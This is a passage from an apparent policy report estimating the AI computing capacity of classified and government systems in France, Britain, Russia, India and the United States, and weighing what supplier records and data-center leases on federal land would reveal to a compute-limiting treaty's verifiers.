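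The commission runs another classified center at Bruyères-le-Châtel for defense companies. CEA's *CCMD* dates it to 2022 and describes a cluster of 768 ordinary processors. Wiber also lists 48 nodes with four Nvidia A100s each, together equivalent to about 60 H100s. The commission built the center because some companies wanted to run confidential jobs that its existing industrial center could not accept. Four companies were using it in October 2025.

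The largest computer planned for Bruyères-le-Châtel is Alice Recoque, a European exascale supercomputer due in 2026 and meant for open research. It will go into a separate building, where the commission has added 24 MW of power. That would support about 18,000 H100e at the usual conversion rate and 44,000 at the best efficiency projected for 2026. The same division of the commission operates both the open and the classified computers, so France would already have the staff to convert Alice Recoque to secret work. But the conversion would be hard to hide, because EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing program, is buying the machine and researchers from other countries will use it.

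### Asgard, the defense ministry's AI supercomputer

Asgard is in Mont-Valérien, a fortress in the Paris suburb of Suresnes. Its name is a French acronym for "sovereign architecture for generating artificial intelligence for research and defense", according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 35* (2025), the record of a parliamentary hearing. The Ministère des Armées (2024) ordered it from HPE, which built El Capitan, and the French telecom company Orange. The ministry inaugurated it on September 4, 2025, according to the OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025), and planned to have it fully operational by the end of the year.

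The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, operates Asgard. The computer has no internet connection, and only French citizens with security clearances may maintain it. In *France preps Europe's fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI*, Ruitenberg (2024) reports that Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, promised computing time to defense companies and other government departments but would not give the machine's capacity. Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* describes a dense cluster of AI accelerators but does not give a chip count.

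Bertrand Rondepierre, AMIAD's director, gave a clue to Asgard's size when he told the hearing in January 2025 that retraining a large language model for defense in a reasonable time would take the agency's entire computer. He was probably referring to Asgard, which had not yet arrived. If the model had 70 billion parameters and a reasonable time was three months, training on 2 trillion tokens would take about 300 H100s at 35% utilization, and training on 15 trillion, as Meta did for its Llama 3 models, would take about 2,300.

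The ministry's announcement points to the upper part of that range or beyond. It mostly describes Asgard as Europe's largest classified computer dedicated to AI, a category that excludes EXA1-HE, but one sentence calls it the largest classified supercomputer in Europe. If that is literally true and refers to AI capacity, Asgard must have more than the roughly 1,900 superchips that EXA1-HE had at the time. The wording may be loose, though, as it often is in press releases.

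The budget gives a rough upper limit on Asgard's size. France set aside €2 billion for all its military AI between 2024 and 2030, including staff and weapons projects. If the ministry spent a tenth of that on Asgard's hardware, it could buy about 6,000 H100e at $35,000 each. A range of 300 to 6,000 H100e seems reasonable, but it is a guess.

France may acquire more classified AI computers after Asgard. Rondepierre warned that Asgard would be obsolete within a few years and said France needed its own AI expertise, particularly for nuclear deterrence. The ministry has also announced a longer-term plan for military AI supercomputers that involves the CEA's weapons division and France's foreign intelligence service.

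### Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), at Aldermaston, west of London, designs and maintains Britain's warheads. The Ministry of Defence took direct control of it from a private consortium in 2021. AWE's largest publicly announced computer is Vulcan, which it ordered from the American company Cray in 2019. Cray's announcement gave an expected speed of more than 7 petaflops (HPCwire, 2019). According to DatacenterDynamics, Vulcan uses AMD's Epyc 7542, a general-purpose processor.

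AWE also bought a 4.3-petaflop Bull machine in 2017, according to insideHPC (2017). By the method used for EXA1-HF, it and Vulcan would together match fewer than 25 H100s. Vulcan probably draws a little over 1 MW, judging by EXA1-HF's efficiency. AWE also deployed an IBM system that year, which would add little AI training capacity unless it contained GPUs.

Britain has generally been open about the size of these computers. In 2006 AWE entered one in the TOP500, which ranked it 31st in the world and published its speed and number of processor cores. AWE's suppliers have also been free to advertise their sales. The details of the weapons simulations are secret.

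The low total for Britain may be out of date. Cray's announcement refers to the cost of running Vulcan for five years, so a replacement is probably due or already in place. If AWE followed the French example, a new machine could have a few thousand AI chips, a hundred times AWE's known capacity, and need only a few megawatts.

A much larger classified cluster would have trouble getting electricity. *Microsoft avait prévu 23 000 GPU NVIDIA pour son supercalculateur* (Legouge, 2026) reported that Microsoft withdrew from a British project with 23,000 Nvidia GPUs because the grid could not supply enough power until the 2030s. The government could give a military site priority, but the grid operator would still know about the connection.

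### Russia's weapons institute and defense ministry

Russia's main nuclear-weapons laboratory, the All-Russian Research Institute of Experimental Physics, is in Sarov, a closed city east of Moscow, and belongs to Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. Little is public about the laboratory's current computers. In 2018 the BBC reported that security officers had arrested several engineers there for trying to mine bitcoin on a 1-petaflop machine from 2011. The machine was not supposed to be online, and the attempt to connect it to the internet alerted the security department. If the published speed is for double precision on ordinary processors, that machine would match only about two H100s. The institute has presumably bought something faster since.

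In 2016, Russian officials made a larger claim about the supercomputer at the National Defense Management Center, the defense ministry's command center in Moscow. They said it ran at 16 petaflops, about eight times as fast as the best Russian machine then on the TOP500, but did not publish a test result or name the chips. The computer would be equivalent to about 16 H100s if the figure was for 16-bit arithmetic, or perhaps 50 if it was for double precision on GPUs of that period.

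Russian companies have had more AI computing than either. Yandex, an internet company, built a cluster with 1,592 Nvidia A100s in 2021, equivalent to about 500 H100s. The United States barred exports of advanced AI chips to Russia the following year, and TSMC stopped making processors for Russian designers.

Some banned chips still reach Russia. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), a civilian laboratory in Dubna, added 16 H100s to its Govorun supercomputer in July 2025. JINR's *Performance of Govorun Supercomputer for AI tasks increased by more than third* (2025) presents this as a major upgrade. If 16 chips raised performance by more than a third, Govorun previously had the equivalent of fewer than 50 H100s.

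The largest reported shipment was hundreds of times bigger. Bloomberg found in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia in about five months, for about $300 million. Each server has room for eight GPUs, so together they could have held about 8,900. The price is about $34,000 per GPU, which is about what servers full of H100s would cost. The buyers were trading companies, and the final users are unknown. If the Russian government got all the servers, it would have more AI computing power than the highest estimate for France's classified machines.

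In March 2026 the Russian government approved a roadmap for supercomputers and AI that involves Rosatom and the arms conglomerate Rostec, according to www1.ru (2026). The arms industry's demand for computing is also growing. Slides presented at Russian Supercomputing Days, an annual conference, cite several government decisions since 2023 that support replacing some physical weapons tests with simulations.

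The National Center for Physics and Mathematics in Sarov, which is meant to develop alternatives to conventional electronics, has been delayed. CNews' *Российский центр создания альтернативной электроники будет стоить 27 миллиардов* (2024) reported that the center would need 27 billion rubles (about $260 million) between 2024 and 2027. The government had originally allocated 5 billion and expected to finish construction by 2025. The center's projects include computers that use light instead of electricity, but these are unlikely to replace Nvidia's chips in AI training soon.

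### India's Anupam computers

The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) in Mumbai designs India's nuclear weapons and does civilian research. Since 1991 it has built its own supercomputers, the Anupam series, largely because the United States restricted supercomputer sales to India. The Department of Atomic Energy has reported that a recent model, Anupam-Atulya, runs at about 1.3 petaflops. This would equal about three H100s if the machine has only ordinary processors, or perhaps 30 if much of the speed comes from GPUs. The machine's power draw is not public but is probably well under 1 MW.

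India's Defence Research and Development Organisation, which develops missiles and other weapons, built the PACE series of computers for aerodynamics in the 1980s and 1990s. It has published much less about its current computers.

BARC could now expand more easily because in January 2025 the United States removed it from the Entity List, to which it had been added after India's 1998 nuclear tests. India also has a large supply of civilian chips. In 2025 the government said a national program had made more than 38,000 AI chips available for rent, mostly in private data centers. A weapons laboratory might train a model on public data using these chips and then adapt it on its own machines, as one might with the Zhengzhou cluster in China.

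### How the four compare with commercial clusters

| Machine | Operator | Chips | Supplier | Power (MW) | Main secret | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXA1-HE | CEA, France | 2,688 Nvidia Grace Hoppers | Bull | about 1.9 | Workload | 2,700 |
| EXA1-HF | CEA, France | 12,960 AMD processors | Bull | 5–6 | Workload | about 70 |
| Asgard | AMIAD, France | Unknown | HPE and Orange | Unknown | Size | 300–6,000 |
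| Vulcan | AWE, Britain | AMD processors | Cray (HPE) | about 1 | Workload | about 15 |
| Sarov machine (2011) | Rosatom, Russia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Successors | about 2 |
| Command-center machine | Defense ministry, Russia | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Chips and workload | 16–50 |
| Anupam-Atulya | BARC, India | Unknown | BARC | below 1 | Chips and workload | 3–30 |

Completing a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the upper limit for most of the Claude models released in 2026, in six months at 35% utilization would take about 18,000 H100 equivalents. France's classified machines have between about 3,000 and 9,000 in total. EXA1-HE alone would need 3.4 years for the same run. The 8,900 GPUs that may have reached Russia through India would need a year even if they were assembled into a single cluster.

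The stricter treaty proposals would still cover the French machines. EXA1-HE could reach Scher and colleagues' proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months. The older processor-only computers matter much less, because EXA1-HF would need well over a year to reach even the lower limit.

Commercial clusters are far larger. Amazon's data center for Anthropic in Indiana has about 260 times the capacity of EXA1-HE. The French AI company Mistral has a 44 MW data center in Bruyères-le-Châtel, the same town as the weapons program's computers. AInauten's *France Advances Europe’s AI Future With NVIDIA Technologies* reports a first deployment there of 18,000 Nvidia GB200s. If 18,000 is the number of GPUs, the site has about 45,000 H100e and could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in under three months. If France wanted to train a frontier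 model for its armed forces, it would get much further with Mistral, which already works with AMIAD, than with its own classified machines. For open research, GENCI, the national agency for academic supercomputing, added 1,456 H100s to its Jean Zay computer in 2024, more than half as many AI chips as EXA1-HE has.

### What the suppliers know

The company that builds a supercomputer has to know the number and type of its chips. It also designs the network that connects them and tells the customer how much power and cooling to provide. If the company maintains the machine, it also learns about repairs and expansions. The company does not need to know what the machine will calculate, because the customer can test it with unclassified programs, as Livermore did with El Capitan.

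Suppliers have disclosed much of this information when governments let them. Atos published the processor count of EXA1-HF, and Cray named AWE as its customer and gave Vulcan's purpose and speed. HPE must know Asgard's size too, so the French government has chosen not to make it public.

These announcements go out of date. EXA1-HE grew by 195 nodes, or 780 superchips, after its first public description, and anyone relying on that description would have underestimated its capacity by almost 30%. The supplier's delivery records would show the additional chips. A treaty register would need to draw on such records continuously.

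The obvious place to check them in Europe is Bull's plant in Angers, the continent's only supercomputer factory according to Boero (2026), in *"On ne pouvait pas décaler", comment Bull a reconstruit son usine*. The company has spent €80 million on the plant and doubled its capacity. The plant also makes servers with Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, according to Leroy (2026), in *Bull fabrique les supercalculateurs qui feront tourner l’IA de demain*. But Atos agreed in 2025 to sell the business to the French state, so a treaty partner might not accept Bull's word about what the state had bought. Nvidia's records of chips shipped to Angers would be a useful independent check, though they might not show which customer received each chip.

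HPE could provide evidence about computers in more than one country, since it built El Capitan and Asgard and owns Cray, which built Vulcan. The US government could probably learn a good deal from HPE and Nvidia about its allies' classified computers. France has limited what HPE can learn after delivery by allowing only cleared French citizens to do maintenance, but HPE would still know what it installed. Secrecy laws and contracts would prevent HPE from telling inspectors unless the governments involved agreed.

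Supplier records are much weaker evidence for India and Russia. India's BARC assembles its own machines, so the companies that sell it processors may not know which computer the processors end up in. The servers that went to Russia passed through an Indian drug company and Russian traders. Dell could have identified the first buyer of each server, but its sales records would not have shown the final user.

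## Commercial AI models and clouds inside classified networks

Private companies trained nearly all the advanced language models known to run on US classified networks. An agency that can buy a good model has little reason to train its own in secret. But it needs AI chips to run the model it buys, and most of those chips could also train one. Amazon alone plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for US government customers, enough for about a million H100e, though part of it will serve unclassified work.

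### How a model reaches a secret network

A trained model consists mainly of adjustable numbers called weights. A trillion weights stored in 8 bits each take up about a terabyte, so a very large model fits on a portable drive. Once someone has carried the file into a secure site and loaded it, the model can run there without contacting the company that made it.

The government can load a commercial model's weights onto its own computers, or a cloud provider can host them in a classified cloud region. Such a region is a group of data centers built for secret work and cut off from the provider's ordinary service. Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through the cloud. Fortune (2026) traces this to a 2024 deal in which the data-analysis company Palantir provided the software platform and Amazon Web Services (AWS) provided the cloud.

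### Venado

Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, is the best-documented case of a commercial model on a government machine. It has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips, equivalent to about 2,600 H100s, and 920 superchips that have only CPUs. It spent its first year on open research in fields such as materials science and disease treatment, but the lab had always planned to move it to a secure network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

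In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025), OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. By late August the machine was on a classified network and running o3, a newer model, for researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Their work includes studying how plutonium ages and checking safeguards against biological threats. OpenAI also promised to selectively review uses related to nuclear security and to provide advice from its researchers with security clearances.

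Venado is too small to train a frontier model in a useful time. At 35% utilization, a training run would take 13 days for 10²⁴ FLOP, 130 days for 10²⁵ and 3.6 years for 10²⁶. Venado is much better suited to running models, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about six because it also requires calculating how to change the weights. A trillion-parameter model needs the memory of roughly a dozen of Venado's chips, so the machine could hold well over 100 copies at once.

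### The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies

The Pentagon sorts cloud systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified data, Level 6 for secret data and Level 7 for the most highly classified. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a Level 5 service for its whole staff, which initially offered Google's Gemini.

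Companies have since made military versions of their models. According to MeriTalk, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026, and by then the service had attracted more than 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, said in Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026) that the department wanted to extend the service to Levels 6 and 7.

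The May 1, 2026 agreements apply to both classified levels. The eight companies are SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. They include model developers and suppliers of the chips or clouds that run the models. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the companies' AI had approval for classified networks, but DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) found it unclear whether all eight had full authorization yet. The Pentagon did not disclose how many chips the companies would supply.

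Use of these systems may also be more limited than the user numbers suggest. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* reports that GenAI.mil users deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents in five months. But an official cited in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) said it was impossible to build agents on the platform or connect it to an inbox. The official also said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription.

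### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused that term in February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on March 3. Three days later, the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion.

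The military was using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran at the time, and Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that even starting the transition would take more than a month. The 180 days ended on September 2. About a week later Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

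Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. On August 27 a federal judge in California struck down the blacklisting, as Weinger (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different procurement law. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform some national-security tasks, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

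The Pentagon can therefore continue to exclude Claude. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

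### The size of the classified cloud regions

Cloud companies do not normally publish the power supply or chip count of their classified regions. The main exception is a plan Amazon announced in November 2025 to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government. MeriTalk noted that Amazon planned to break ground in 2026 but gave no locations or detailed construction schedule.

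At the usual 130 MW per 100,000 H100e, 1.3 gigawatts would support about 1 million H100e. The budget would also pay for about 1 million, at the $50,000 per H100e that Amazon's New Carlisle data center cost. The same 1.3 gigawatts would support almost 1.5 million at the efficiency projected for the QTS site in Utah. The NSA's two large computing centers have about a tenth as much power.

The classified part will be smaller, because Amazon will divide the capacity among three regions and one of them, AWS GovCloud, is for sensitive unclassified work. heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* describes the three regions as physically and logically separate from the commercial cloud. Amazon has not published the split. If the two classified regions, AWS Top Secret and AWS Secret, received between a quarter and three quarters of the total, they would gain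 250,000 to 750,000 H100e at the usual rate. Even a tenth of the total would exceed the highest estimate for the weapons laboratories and the NSA combined, about 95,000.

Existing classified cloud regions are probably much smaller, since intelligence agencies complained in May 2026 that they lacked the chips to run the newest commercial models.

### Why agencies would rather buy than train

The economic argument against secret frontier training is strong. AI companies spread the cost of a model over millions of customers, while an agency would have to pay all of it. At $200 million, the ceiling on the Pentagon's 2025 contracts, an agency could buy about 5,700 H100 equivalents, which would take 19 months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. It would still need researchers, training data and computing time for experiments.

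Models also go out of date quickly. Michael said that the leader in AI changes every month, or even every week, and that relying on a single model had been a mistake. An agency that built its own model would run a similar risk. The War Department described its policy in 2025 as "a commercial-first approach".

The break with Anthropic was a good test of this argument because a supplier had refused the military's terms. The Pentagon turned to Anthropic's competitors rather than training its own frontier model. However, its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the competitors' models would go into "government-owned environments", according to eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*, so the department may want more control over the computers even if it buys the models.

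Open models, whose weights anyone can download, could give agencies much of the independence they still want. Michael told CNBC that the May agreements deliberately included them. No company can withdraw a copy the government already holds, and government engineers can inspect it and train it further. The best open models were some months behind the leading closed ones in late 2026, but for many agencies that lag would be a minor drawback compared with having to build a frontier model.

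This argument depends on companies continuing to offer better models than an agency could make, and it applies only to general-purpose models. Intelligence agencies have data that no company has, which gives them a reason to do some training of their own.

### Plans to train on classified data

In March 2026, The Decoder, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that the Pentagon planned to let companies train AI models on classified data. Commercial models could already read secret documents to answer questions about them, but retained nothing from them. Further training would make surveillance reports or battlefield assessments part of a model's weights.

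The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon intended to test the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. OpenAI had already done related work for the nuclear laboratories. In Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025), Sasha Baker, the company's head of national security policy, described tools built on smaller, more specialized datasets.

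This is further training of a finished model, so it supports the view that agencies will buy their frontier models. But it would also make such training routine on classified computers. A model can repeat what it has learned, so one trained on many kinds of secrets might reveal some of them to users without the right clearance. The Pentagon might therefore need several versions, each trained separately, and would have to repeat the training whenever it adopted a newer model.

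### Unit 8200's language model

Israel's Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit that intercepts communications, developed its own large language model. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, cites three Israeli security sources who confirmed that the model existed. One source said the unit had trained it on 100 billion words of Arabic, some of them from intercepted conversations between Palestinians. Training was still under way in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether the army had begun using the model.

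Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, gave the reasons in a public lecture. OpenAI had refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let the unit install it on an offline system. The models available at the time handled formal Arabic but not spoken dialects, and the internet had little written dialect to train them on. The unit got the expertise it needed after October 2023, when reservists who worked on language models at technology companies joined it.

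American agencies no longer face the first obstacle, since several companies now install their models on classified networks. The shortage of public data is harder to solve with commercial products, because an agency that wants a model to understand a rare dialect, or the signals from a particular radar, has to supply the examples itself. It could usually use them to further train a commercial or open model. Public information about the Israeli project doesn't establish whether Unit 8200 started with such a model or trained one from scratch.

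Either way, the project was probably small. Arabic text might need two tokens per word, so the dataset would be about 200 billion tokens. The model's size is not public, but if it had 70 billion parameters, one pass through the data would have taken about 8 × 10²² FLOP. A hundred H100s could do that in four weeks at 35% utilization. The case shows that an intelligence agency will train a language model when it cannot buy a suitable one. It is weak evidence that any agency would attempt a frontier model, which would take over 1,000 times as much computing.

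### How much computing each activity needs

"Training an AI model on classified computers" can describe jobs that differ more than 10,000-fold in size. The table compares some of them with the work of running a model. The sizes are illustrative, except in the first row.

| Activity | Example | Compute | Time on Venado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model from scratch | Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.6 years |
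| Training a specialized model from scratch | 70 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 8 × 10²² FLOP | 26 hours |
| Extensive further training | 100 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 8 days |
| Modest further training | 100 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2 hours |
| Running a model | 100 billion parameters, 50 million prompts of 5,000 tokens each | 5 × 10²² FLOP | 2 days |

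The times are based on 35% utilization for training and 10% for running models, because running them often leaves a chip's arithmetic units waiting for data. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the parameter counts include only those in use. Further training that uses reinforcement learning can go well above the figures in the table.

The modest job would fall below 10²² FLOP, the lowest monitoring threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. The extensive job would use six times the compute the treaty allows for further training, but it would occupy Venado for only about a week.

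GenAI.mil handled "tens of millions" of prompts in its first five months, which could plausibly mean 50 million. On these assumptions, about 40 H100s running around the clock could have processed them all, though the service would have needed several times that many for busy hours. Chat at this level therefore cannot explain why the Pentagon wants hundreds of thousands of chips.

Agents could need more H100s than the middle estimate for the Pentagon's proposed government-owned AI Arsenal clusters. By the same calculation, they would need about 700,000 if each of the department's 3 million personnel had agents that processed 10 million tokens a day.

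### Turning those chips to training

A connected fleet of 700,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five days. The government could also use part of a fleet for training while the rest continued to serve users. If half of Amazon's expansion were classified, a tenth of that half would be 50,000 H100e, which could finish the same run in 67 days.

The network might prevent these chips from being used for a large training run, which needs fast links among thousands of chips. Running a model is less demanding, because each copy can run independently on a group of a dozen or so chips. Some chips are likely to be spread among many bases, where they would be hard to use together, because frontier models need a cloud connection that Defense One (2026) considers too unreliable for troops in the field. However, Amazon's new regions will offer tools for "model training and customization",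 along with Nvidia chips and Amazon's Trainium chips, according to insideHPC's *AWS to Invest up to $50B in AI Supercomputing* (2025). At least some of the clusters should therefore have networks suitable for training.

An agency that already has a leading model's weights on its network would also need less computing for a secret program, because it could skip the original training run and try to improve the copy. Venado alone could perform 10²⁵ FLOP of further training in about four months. For a closed model, the agency would need the developer's cooperation or have to break its contract, but an open model has no such barrier.

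For now, secret frontier training looks wasteful because agencies can buy commercial models. A strict treaty could change that if it stopped companies from training better models, because agencies could no longer count on buying an improved one every few months. A government that suspected its rivals of cheating might then want to train its own, and it would already have the chips, a good model to start from and staff with experience of further training. The provider's cleared employees would probably notice if a customer reserved tens of thousands of chips for two months in a classified cloud region, but perhaps nobody outside the government would notice the same training run on a government-owned cluster.

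## Commercial AI data centers on Energy Department and military land

The Energy Department and the armed forces are offering land to private companies for AI data centers far larger than any known classified computer. The three biggest projects, in Ohio, Kentucky and South Carolina, are planned to total 12.8 gigawatts (GW). At the usual conversion rate, that would support almost 10 million H100e, about 100 times the highest estimate for the weapons laboratories and the NSA combined. None of the three was known to be running by December 2026, and some of the planned capacity may never be built. Private companies would own the buildings and sell most of the computing commercially. However, some sites may be behind military fences, and the Army wants a share of the computing.

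### The Energy Department sites

The Energy Department first asked companies about 16 possible sites, including Los Alamos, Sandia and the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear warheads. According to its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), the department wanted construction to start by the end of 2025 and the first data centers to open by the end of 2027. In July 2025 it chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River (Akers, *Updates on AI/Data Centers and Advanced Reactors*, 2025).

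Paducah, a former uranium-enrichment plant in western Kentucky, is the furthest along of the four. The investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate a 1.8 GW campus there, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). NextEra Energy plans to supply it with 2 GW of new gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. The department expects private investors to spend more than $100 billion and construction to finish in 2031.

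The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data center at Savannah River, its tritium site in South Carolina, according to the agency's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026). About 2 GW of on-site generation would start with natural gas and later move to nuclear power. The NNSA stressed that the selection was not a final award.

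The other two sites have stalled. Idaho has by far the most land, about 44,000 acres, but the department does not appear to have announced a developer, although it had expected to choose one by the end of 2025. At Oak Ridge, the department received proposals for two parcels and then turned them down, at least for the time being. Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reported in August 2026 that officials wanted to concentrate on signing leases in Kentucky and Ohio. (The classified Government Computing Facility planned at Oak Ridge is a separate project.)

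The largest project, in Ohio, was not one of the original four. NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land* describes a planned 10 GW data center with its own gas generators at Portsmouth, another former enrichment plant. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of about $250 billion that would let OpenAI lease the campus. The government controls the electricity for the site, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping decide which AI company would get it.

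### The Air Force and Army bases

In October 2025 the Air Force offered to lease land at five bases for private AI data centers. AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers* puts the total at about 3,100 acres, more than two-thirds of it at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Only projects that needed more than 100 MW of power and cost at least $500 million qualified.

Companies do not seem to have been very interested. Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal* reported that nobody would bid for the land at Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee. The Air Force does not appear to have announced a developer for any of the other four bases. It has also offered twelve parcels in Alaska, according to the War Department.

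In March 2026 the Army conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle for a data center project at Fort Bliss, Texas, and the data-center company CyrusOne for one at Dugway Proving Ground, Utah, according to *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (U.S. Army, 2026). The Army expected computing to begin at Fort Bliss in fiscal 2027 and at Dugway in fiscal 2029, but both companies still had to negotiate their leases.

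In November the Army offered land at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, which had also been in its January offer. This time it also wanted developers to build power plants. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the notice as ruling out any proposal for a data center alone.

| Site | Land | Planned power for computing | Developer or tenant | Status in late 2026 |
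|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Part of a 3,475-acre site | 10,000 MW | OpenAI, in talks to lease | Energy Department working on leases in August |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Up to 700 acres | 1,800 MW | Brookfield | Partnership announced; power agreement needs state approval |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 3,103 acres in ten tracts | 1,000 MW | Amentum | Chosen for lease negotiations |
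| Idaho National Laboratory | About 44,000 acres | Not announced | None announced | No known selection |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 245 acres in two parcels | Not announced | None | Proposals turned down for now |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | 1,384 acres | Not announced | Carlyle | Conditionally selected |
| Dugway, Utah | 1,201 acres | Not announced | CyrusOne | Conditionally selected |
| Five Air Force bases | About 3,100 acres | Over 100 MW per project | None announced | No bids at Arnold |
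| Nine Army bases | Thousands of acres | Not announced | None yet | Offered in November |

Acreage is a poor guide to how much computing a site will have. Argonne National Laboratory proposed putting 1 GW on 110 acres, over three times the density planned at Paducah. Even at Paducah's density, the Fort Bliss and Dugway parcels could each hold more than 3 GW, but developers may not be able to get that much electricity.

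Under the published terms, private companies would own the chips, although most developers have not said which companies. A developer may own only the building and rent it to an AI company that brings its own hardware. In Ohio, Nvidia's guarantee would cover the construction debt and the lease but not the chips. A separate deal to buy the chips could reach $350 billion, enough for 10 million H100e at $35,000 each.

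### Who pays, and what the government gets

The developers would bear almost all the costs. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for Savannah River calls for a company to design, finance, build, own, operate and eventually dismantle the data center and its power supply. The January solicitation from the U.S. Army (2026) has similar terms. Military leases can last up to 50 years.

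The armed forces rely on a law that lets them lease out land they are not using but want to keep. They must get at least fair market value in return, in cash or in kind. The Air Force wants money, plus first claim on the output of any on-site power plant when the public grid fails. The Army's November terms are more demanding and would require a developer to keep the base running for 14 days without the grid, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*. The Energy Department wanted mostly cash for its land in Idaho but would consider other contributions, possibly including electricity or computing, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

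The Army and the Air Force differ most in what they want from the computers. The U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* explains that the sites are mainly for commercial customers, and that the service may buy computing from them under a separate agreement but does not promise to. The Army would receive a dedicated share of each data center's computing power in exchange for the lease, The Washington Times (2026) reported. According to Task & Purpose, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called the Fort Bliss project "the first hyper-scale data center that the Pentagon has ever done", although Carlyle would finance and run it.

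The size of the Army's share is not public. At the usual conversion rate, 5% of a 1 GW data center would be about 38,000 H100e, nearly as much as El Capitan.

### Inside or outside the fence

A data center on base land can be outside the base's security perimeter. The Air Force says it will try to move the fence so that workers can reach the site without going through base security. Where the location makes that impossible, construction workers and operators will have to meet the base's security requirements.

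The Energy Department's original list included land inside the secure perimeters of two National Energy Technology Laboratory campuses, and a fenced site with a controlled gate and patrols at the Kansas City plant that makes parts for nuclear weapons. Sandia advertised its position on an Air Force base as "added security". The department chose none of these for bids. At Savannah River, which covers 310 square miles, a developer needs a site-use permit, which may involve moving a boundary. Final access rules for the Amentum project do not appear to be public.

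The government can keep some control over a site even if it moves the fence. The law firm Perkins Coie's guide for developers, *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026), warns that federal agencies may retain the right to regulate and inspect a project throughout construction and operation.

### What stays on the public record

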